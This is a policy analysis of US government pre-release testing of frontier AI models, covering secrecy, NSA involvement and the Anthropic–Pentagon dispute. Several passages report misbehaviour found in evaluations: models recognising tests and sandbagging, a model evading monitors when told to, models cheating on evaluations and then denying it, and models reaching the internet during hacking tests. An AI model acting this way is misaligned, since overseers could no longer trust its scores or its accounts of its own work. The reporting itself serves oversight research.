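If a developer released four models in seven weeks, or one about every 12 days, and gave the government each model 30 days before launch, testers would have two or three of its models at any one time. The average is the 30-day review period divided by the 12.25 days between releases, or about 2.4.

The developer could still launch a model every 12 days because the reviews overlap, but each model would reach customers 30 days later. The bigger problem is that findings arrive late. If testers receive models on days 0, 12 and 24, they finish with the first on day 30, when the other two may already contain the same fault. This is a reason to hold weekly meetings like those UK AISI had with OpenAI, where engineers hear about a problem while they are still building the next version.

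Five companies had announced agreements with CAISI by May 2026. If all five worked at this pace, about 12 models would be under review at once. An office with 30 staff could assign two or three people to each model only if all of them worked on reviews full time. One developer working at this pace would alone supply about two and a half models a month, slightly more than the average rate implied by CAISI's count.

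Shortening each review to 12 days would reduce the load to one of this developer's models at a time. But reviews that short usually catch only the obvious problems, as Charnock and colleagues warned. Testers could instead fully review the most capable of the four models and quickly check smaller or cheaper versions. That would work only if they could tell in advance which versions were similar enough to skip the full review.

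### Why a model can pass and still be dangerous

Mythos Preview shows the risk of not testing every version of a model. After its first test, UK AISI received a newer version. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone would produce a gap that large on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time if both versions had a 45% chance of completing it. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

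Changes can also make a product safer. The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the public version's protections, so a bad answer from it would not have proved that customers could get the same one. UK AISI used a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for its alignment tests in November 2025, according to its *Investigating models for misalignment*. Results from a snapshot apply to the finished product only if the developer changes little afterwards or someone repeats the tests.

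Short access and small budgets tend to make models look weaker than they are. In the Mythos tests, the model kept getting further into the simulated network as UK AISI let it process more text, up to the limit the institute had set. An attacker with more money could go beyond that limit. A failed attempt shows only that the model could not do the task within a particular budget, which is a good reason for testers to publish the budget with the score.

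Some tests have also become too easy. UK AISI estimates the longest hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and solved almost all the longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure how capable the models were. The exploit test used on Kimi K3 stayed useful only slightly longer. In July the strongest models achieved the test's most serious result for about half the flaws, and in September Astra scored 100%, Gooding reports.

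Restricted access has limited some government testing. When UK AISI investigated whether models cheat in tests, it could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of part of the analysis. eWeek reported that UK AISI received no early access to Mythos 5.1.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI found in April 2026 that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments could identify the institute by name and work out who was operating it. A model that knows this could behave well for the examiner or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught. The experiment doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still lists awareness of being tested as a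 limit on what the company's good results prove.

Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction, because a model that cheats successfully gets a score that overstates its hacking skill. Every model examined in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to get the answer in a forbidden way, for example by searching for it online or attacking the test software. Asking a model afterwards is unreliable, because the models often failed to admit what they had done, and their written reasoning often left it out. UK AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and it warned that faster releases could leave evaluators too little time to do this.

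A model can do harm before it is released. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment comes too late for some dangers, since someone could steal the model or the company's own staff could misuse it. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) makes a related point, urging policymakers to consider loss of control, in which agents act against their operators' wishes, as well as misuse by customers.

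The companies' experience in 2026 supports this concern. Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration mistake let Claude models reach the open internet during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When OpenAI realised how capable Astra might be, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored the model's work inside the company and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused any internal work that did not meet the new rules.

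Government testers have also begun to examine how companies use models internally before release. In July 2026 UK AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that companies use on their own internal agents. That work has to start when employees begin using a model, which may be long before the company sets a launch date. The 30-day review in EO 14409 does not protect against a model that escapes or misbehaves while its developer is still deciding whether to release it.

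## What secrecy protects and what it hides

Most of what the public knows about CAISI's test results dates from before June 2026, when White House officials told the centre to stop publishing them. The NSA's newer benchmark has been classified from the start. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains information about how to build it. But officials have also withheld the general rules of the testing scheme, which seem much less useful to an attacker.

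### Why testers need secrets

A good question for testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear bomb would concern a step where amateur designs fail. Anyone who read the question would learn which step that was, and the marking scheme would show how to get past it. Even the marks are sensitive, because a published list of the model's correct answers would confirm that those answers work.

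The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. If the NSA announced how well a model must hack to count as covered, criminals would know which models were worth stealing, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But anyone can already compare models on public hacking tests, or infer that somebody considers a model dangerous when its launch is restricted, as when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations in June.

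Companies also need confidentiality. Few would give CAISI a model without safeguards if they expected the test results to become public soon afterward.

Testers also hide their questions to keep them out of models' training data, but they can often still publish the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI developed the questions with CAISI and held them back from wide distribution, but published its main findings. About 30 models got roughly half the questions right, the best about 67%, and the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

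### Nuclear testing

The results of testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons may have to stay secret too. Under US law, "restricted data" covers the design of nuclear weapons regardless of who produces the information. A correct answer that a chatbot works out by itself could be legally secret as soon as it appears, and the company's ordinary staff would have no clearance to read it.

NSM-25 gave this work to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. According to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the NNSA was to lead nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government, including attempts to break models' safeguards. The department would also supply facilities and help coordinate chemical and biological assessments.

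The NNSA had in fact started with Claude six months earlier, in April 2024. The work went roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic installed a version of Claude in a top-secret environment, where specialists could ask questions that contained secrets.
2. The specialists spent about a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of successive models.
3. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help to distinguish weapons work from ordinary nuclear physics, medicine or power generation. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances could use it.
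4. Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts.
5. The company began running the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

In the third step, the government cleverly turned secret knowledge into a description vague enough to share outside classified settings but precise enough for an engineer to use.

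Anthropic published an account of the project in August 2025 and offered the approach to other developers. The company reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests, catching roughly 95% of the weapons questions and wrongly flagging none of the harmless ones. But neither the company nor the agency disclosed the indicators, the specialists' questions or, most importantly, whether Claude had ever told the specialists anything that would help a bomb-maker.

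That last omission makes the filter's value hard to judge. Khlaaf's claim that it is security theatre depends on Claude having no nuclear secrets to reveal, but a capable model might work some of them out or assemble them from public sources. Outsiders cannot see the classified results, which would probably settle the matter.

The NNSA could not easily publish just the answer to that question. A "no" would do little harm, but people trying to build a bomb would learn from a "yes" which model to use. If the agency published only the "no" answers, people would soon take its silence to mean "yes". It therefore has a reason to say nothing in either case.

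Publishing the filter's performance in ordinary use, by contrast, would reveal nothing about weapons. The reported absence of false alarms does not rule out a large number of them in ordinary use. If 100 of the test prompts were harmless, a filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). With a 3% false-alarm rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would flag 30,000 of them.

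### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to do similar work in other fields. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose founding members included the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Homeland Security Department and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

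The taskforce combines CAISI's expertise in AI models with the weapons laboratories' knowledge of the dangers. A company can negotiate with one civilian office, which then brings in cleared specialists for the classified testing. CAISI can advise the company, for example, to strengthen a particular filter without revealing the secret that prompted the advice.

NIST's announcements name the taskforce's members and describe their aims but report no results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the taskforce has tested a model or whether its members have disagreed about one.

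### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI began to lose its freedom to speak publicly in May 2026. On 5 May it published an announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Gold reported that the White House soon had CAISI take the announcement down because it would conflict with the coming executive order. The announcement named the three companies and outlined what they had agreed to, but it contained no test results, so the conflict was presumably over who would be in charge.

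Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put EO 14409 into effect. The instruction became public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Concern was growing at the time that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

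Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack or a hazardous biology answer, but it does not justify stopping all the reports, which had mostly been scores and comparisons. Britain's institute and Anthropic itself had already published detailed accounts of what Mythos Preview could do, so stopping CAISI's reports kept little from attackers. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. This rivalry may explain the halt at least as well as the danger of misuse does.

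Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help later researchers and support the outside organisations that companies rely on to examine their models. Budd accepted the NSA's role and asked the White House only to allow publication "to the extent possible". The White House could grant this modest request and still keep every weapons-related answer secret.

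Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, went further on 13 August in a letter published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the specific justification for removing the documentation on the agreements and for blocking the reports. Khanna also pointed out that under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and, "as appropriate", publish what it found. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing those results.

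Of the two examples, Khanna's is the stronger argument against the halt. A report that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party slogans does not help anyone break into a network or make a pathogen. If CAISI had such results and officials withheld them, the usual reasons for secrecy did not apply.

Publication has since resumed only in part. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, but that was a Chinese model tested with a foreign partner. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

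On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the centre's draft guidance until 22 February. "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The centre is again publishing test methods, and the document does not report how any particular model performed.

ABC News contrasts the secrecy of AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI testers, because AI test results could help someone do harm in a way that crash ratings don't. But it does apply to much of what CAISI used to publish, including its ranking of DeepSeek's model against American ones.

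### The lawsuit over the August framework

Unlike a test report, the framework for early access contains rules rather than results. It was unclassified when officials finished it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that EO 14409 calls for classifying only the benchmarking, and that each model released under the framework is subject to rules nobody can examine in time. It adds that California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal ones required. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's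 secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration has already retaliated against an AI company and has not earned blind trust.

The government's first response to Protect Democracy's request was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked out except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then still declined to produce the main documents.

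On 30 October, the government refused to release the records and provided an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index's contents.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing security information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
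| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework after August, or the earlier description of it as unclassified may have been careless. Either way, the White House had already briefed company staff on its contents, and some of those staff had described the framework to reporters. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

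The 2015 law is also an odd basis for withholding the framework. It protects cyber-threat information that companies share with the government, but the framework is a set of rules that officials wrote. The claim of business confidentiality makes more sense for the 28 messages, because the government took the partners' names from customer lists that companies had given it in confidence.

The index shows that officials began approving partners for a covered model on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and a day before OpenAI announced its restricted launch. They were apparently running part of the scheme before they had finished its rules. If partners come from the companies' customer lists, a water company or rural hospital that is not already a customer may have little chance of early access.

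Secrecy also helps the companies that are allowed to see the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework's text published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Officials have considered extending the framework to open-weight models, so those developers may eventually face rules they had no chance to comment on.

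### Who checks the NSA's benchmark?

Publishing the framework would still leave the benchmark secret. The Federation of American Scientists objected in October 2026 that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes, because the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold.

Mistakes are likely in this kind of testing. In Britain's July 2026 tests, faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible, and outsiders know this because the institute disclosed it. If a classified benchmark had the same fault, a dangerous model could fail the affected tasks, score below the threshold and avoid review. The NSA may well check for such faults, but outsiders cannot confirm that it does.

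The NSA also has an interest in where the threshold is set. Its deputy director has said that the agency wants access to all the models, and a lower threshold would cover more of them. There is no evidence that the NSA has set the threshold to get access to more models, but because the threshold is secret, outsiders would not notice if it had.

As a remedy, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud computing services.

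The assessors would be more independent of the AI companies than of the Defense Department, because the department would choose them and the NSA is part of it. Including a laboratory that answers to the Energy Department would partly solve this problem.

The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. But much of the checking could happen before any model arrives. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and five are broken. An assessor who examined 10 tasks at random would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one broken task, and examining 20 would raise that to about 93%. A few weeks' work once or twice a year would catch many serious faults without delaying a launch.

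Under the second half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the applicant maintains software used in hospitals and can install a patch within a week. This would largely avoid the government's argument about customer lists, because officials could publish the criteria without naming any partners. Published criteria would also give a rejected hospital some grounds for complaint.

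*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose their own. This would help with commercial audits but would not by itself open the NSA's benchmark to inspection.

### Publishing some of it, later

How long something needs to stay secret depends on what it is. Some nuclear questions may be dangerous for as long as people can build bombs, but a launch date only needs to stay secret until the launch.

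| Information | When the danger mostly ends | What could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear questions and answers | Perhaps never | That a test took place and who ran it |
| A software flaw found with a model | When most users have installed the patch | The number of flaws found and repaired |
| The hacking threshold | When ordinary models exceed it | Old thresholds and the general method |
| Results for an unreleased model | At release, or after repairs | The version tested, length of access, advice given and the company's response |
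| Rules of the review | No obvious danger for most of them | The text, with any sensitive passages removed |

A delayed summary would suit most test results. CAISI could publish one 90 days after each launch, leaving out test questions and anything that would help an attacker. The developer might have replaced the model by then, so the summary would be of limited use to customers, but it would let outsiders judge the testers, who now get no credit for good advice and no blame for missing something. CAISI would have to set the schedule in advance and apply it to every model. Otherwise people would read a missing summary as bad news, as they would the NNSA's silence. Every summary would also have to leave out nuclear results, because if only some did, people would read the omission the same way.

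Briefings to Congress are better suited to covering the threshold and the NSA's decisions about particular models. The intelligence committees have secure rooms and cleared staff, and Congress controls the agencies' budgets. A committee could ask how many models the NSA had labelled, how many developers had refused a review, and whether anyone had later found a danger the tests missed. However, members could not repeat the classified answers in public, and few of them could judge the quality of a benchmark. A separate report from an outside assessor with a clearance would make the briefings more useful to them.

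## Whether access for testing leads to military use

Outsiders cannot see what the NSA does with a model after a classified test, so they have to judge the critics' claim about militarisation from contracts, court records and press reports. These sources clearly show that American forces use commercial AI models, but it is harder to tell whether access for testing led to that use.

The claim that access for testing leads to military use would gain support if one agency used the same version of a model, or the same agreement, for both testing and operations. The support would be stronger if an agency put a model to military use because it had received the model for testing. Military use through ordinary contracts, whether or not anyone had tested the model before release, would count against the claim. Testing that comes before military use is weak evidence by itself, because a company that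 wants to work with the government may seek testing and contracts at about the same time.

### How the models reached the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The appeals court order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) connects that early use with "various military operations". Neither court gives a month, so the use may have begun before or after Anthropic signed its testing agreement in August 2024. The NNSA had started testing Claude in April 2024, but no public record links that testing to the Pentagon's use.

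Anthropic then went through the usual steps for a defence supplier. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In June it approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the California court's order, Judge Rita Lin does not mention any CAISI evaluation among these steps.

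Claude Gov also differs from the commercial models that the American and British institutes were helping Anthropic protect. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service to suit the agency's work. National security customers wanted fewer refusals from the start, so they would have learned little about the product they were buying from a test of the commercial safeguards.

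The dates for the four companies that the Pentagon hired that month don't follow a single pattern.

| Company | Testing agreement announced | Pentagon contract | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | July 2025 | First of the four |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | July 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Google | May 2026 | July 2025 | Deal reported in April 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | July 2025 | Pentagon trying out its models by June 2026 |

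The best evidence against the critics is that Google and xAI got their Pentagon contracts about ten months before NIST announced their agreements with CAISI. By the time of that announcement, Google had also signed a deal for classified use of its Gemini models, according to Axios, citing The Information. Either company may have shown CAISI a model earlier without an announcement, but nothing public suggests that the Pentagon was waiting for test results.

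OpenAI's timeline fits the critics' account, since testing came first, then the contract, then classified work. Anthropic's partly fits too. But both companies had products the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon hired their two untested rivals at the same time. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain and describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies. That supports the broader complaint about close ties, but it doesn't show that testing led to military use.

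### Classified networks and operations in 2026

Each time the Pentagon plans to deploy a new version of Claude, it and the cloud companies that host the model check its security and run their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

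Military testing leads to military use when its purpose is to decide whether a model is good enough to use. Such testing requires neither early access nor CAISI's results. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon was trying out models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. By September it had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use and expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

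Reports of use in actual operations also suggest that models reach the military through contractors. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic later submitted to a court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. That would mean Claude reached the operation through another company's software. Fox News reported that the military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, with people making the final decisions. That description is too vague to link to any particular model or test.

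Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, offers more direct evidence that the military doesn't need testing access to use a model. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios in April that it was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, including open-source models made in China. Anyone can download open-source models, so the command would not need an agreement with their developers. It also had dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026. Novotny said the command would not deploy fully autonomous hacking tools and that existing military rules would protect places such as hospitals and schools.

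### The limits that Anthropic kept

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use a product it already had. By January 2026 the company's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

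In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each ban. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. That ban is therefore partly a judgement about what the law should forbid, which the Pentagon could fairly say was not a supplier's job. He objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave, which is closer to a manufacturer's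 warning about its own product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the bans. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

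### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who had led the negotiations, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic wanted to constrain the military beyond what the law required and might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that the company had aired the dispute in the press while the two sides were still negotiating.

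Two incidents had added to Michael's distrust. At a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either ban. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software.

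The telephone call is the more persuasive example, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer. But the call would have applied only to the two prohibited uses, and Anthropic had offered it as a way to relax those restrictions. The evidence from the operation is weaker, because Michael did not identify any step the company took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

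A supplier's control can be dangerous even if the supplier means well. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

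### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the formal label, dated 3 March, on two laws. Under one of them, Congress had sent challenges to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in the federal district court in northern California. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the law whose challenges it hears, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

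On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that it should have let the company respond first.

The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Nobody rebutted its evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and relied instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found that hard to reconcile with an email about the contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label: "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the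 Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, whose definition of supply chain risk covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reading, an honest company can be a supply chain risk if its restrictions might deny the military a function it wants.

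The majority answered the evidence that Anthropic has no remote switch by arguing that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. That is true, but the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Lin noted that the government had not discussed those tests in its record or explained why they would miss a hidden bias. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If tests cannot be trusted to find hidden behaviour, the Pentagon has the same problem with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

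On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, raises a similar concern about the ordinary limits suppliers write into their licences.

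Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The label under the 2018 law remains in force, while Lin's ruling set aside the other label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

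Anthropic was the company that lost its military business, even though it had worked with government testers under an announced agreement for much longer than Google or xAI. CAISI's testing had little to do with the loss, and the Pentagon's stated reasons did not include a bad result from a government safety test. Even if testing draws companies into military work, it did not make Anthropic accept the military's terms.

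### The NSA's experiments with Mythos

The critics' strongest evidence comes from the same months. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave some government partners access. By April those partners included CAISI and the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

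The NSA's experiments, which *The New York Times* reported in August, involved American military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One.

This kind of evaluation is hard to separate from an operation. If the model finds a real weakness in an Iranian network, the NSA learns something about the model and also gains a possible way into the network. Defense One does not report that the agency has used the model to break into any network, but the experiments go well beyond checking whether Mythos is safe to release.

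The NSA case meets part of the standard set out at the start. The agency now both decides which models count as covered under EO 14409 and has its own uses for them. In September, David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was also looking at using AI to sort through the intelligence it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

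The link from testing to military use is weaker. The NSA had Mythos Preview in April, but Trump signed EO 14409 only in June, so the order's early-access scheme cannot explain how the agency got the model. Anthropic had offered Mythos for defensive work. The experiments therefore suggest that access for defence can lead to work against foreign networks. That worry is reasonable, but it is different from the claim about safety tests.

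Anthropic may not have objected to that growth either. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive hacking in January. If similar terms cover Mythos, the NSA was using the model as agreed. Defense One reports that the agency has special exemptions in its dealings with the company.

Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why it would work on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that the NSA can abandon an experiment without much harm, whereas a commander cannot easily replace a model during a battle. That would justify the difference in treatment for now, but less convincingly if the NSA came to rely on Mythos for its daily work.

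### How much would have happened anyway

Most of the known military use would have happened even if CAISI had never signed a safety-testing agreement. Google and xAI would almost certainly still have won their Pentagon contracts in July 2025, since they won them before they signed such agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic probably would have too, because the Pentagon had its own money, security vetting and tests. Palantir could still have supplied software that contained Claude, and Cyber Command could still have downloaded Chinese models.

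Personal contacts are the main reason for doubt. Anthropic was an early partner of government testers and the first of the four companies to do classified work. Officials who got to know its staff through testing may have recommended the company to colleagues elsewhere in government. But a company keen to help with national security and willing to get its staff cleared would have done well in both testing and classified work even if neither had contributed to the other.

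Early access probably made the biggest difference with Mythos, and it mostly affected timing. If Anthropic had kept the model from every government office, the NSA would have had to wait for something comparable. The delay would probably have been weeks or months, since in April OpenAI was already offering a competing hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign government offices.

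Testing could lead more directly to military use than it has so far. EO 14409 gives the NSA a reason to receive a powerful model before its release and does not limit that access to testing. NSPM-11 adds to the pressure by calling for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports. An inspector general could check what happens on the 31st day. If the NSA gives up the model and later buys it under a separate contract, testing and procurement are still distinct. If its analysts keep using the copy they received for review, critics will have the direct link between testing and military use that they have lacked so far.

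## Pressure and dependence between governments and AI companies

Under a voluntary scheme, a company can refuse to share a model and the government can buy from another company. Critics of close ties expect both freedoms to shrink as the company comes to depend on the government's favour and agencies come to depend on the model. A dispute in June 2026 tested this expectation. It involved a model that the NSA was already using and whose safeguards government testers had examined before its release.

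### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It put Fable on general sale with filters that pass risky questions about hacking or biology to an older model, and released Mythos only to vetted organisations that defend networks.

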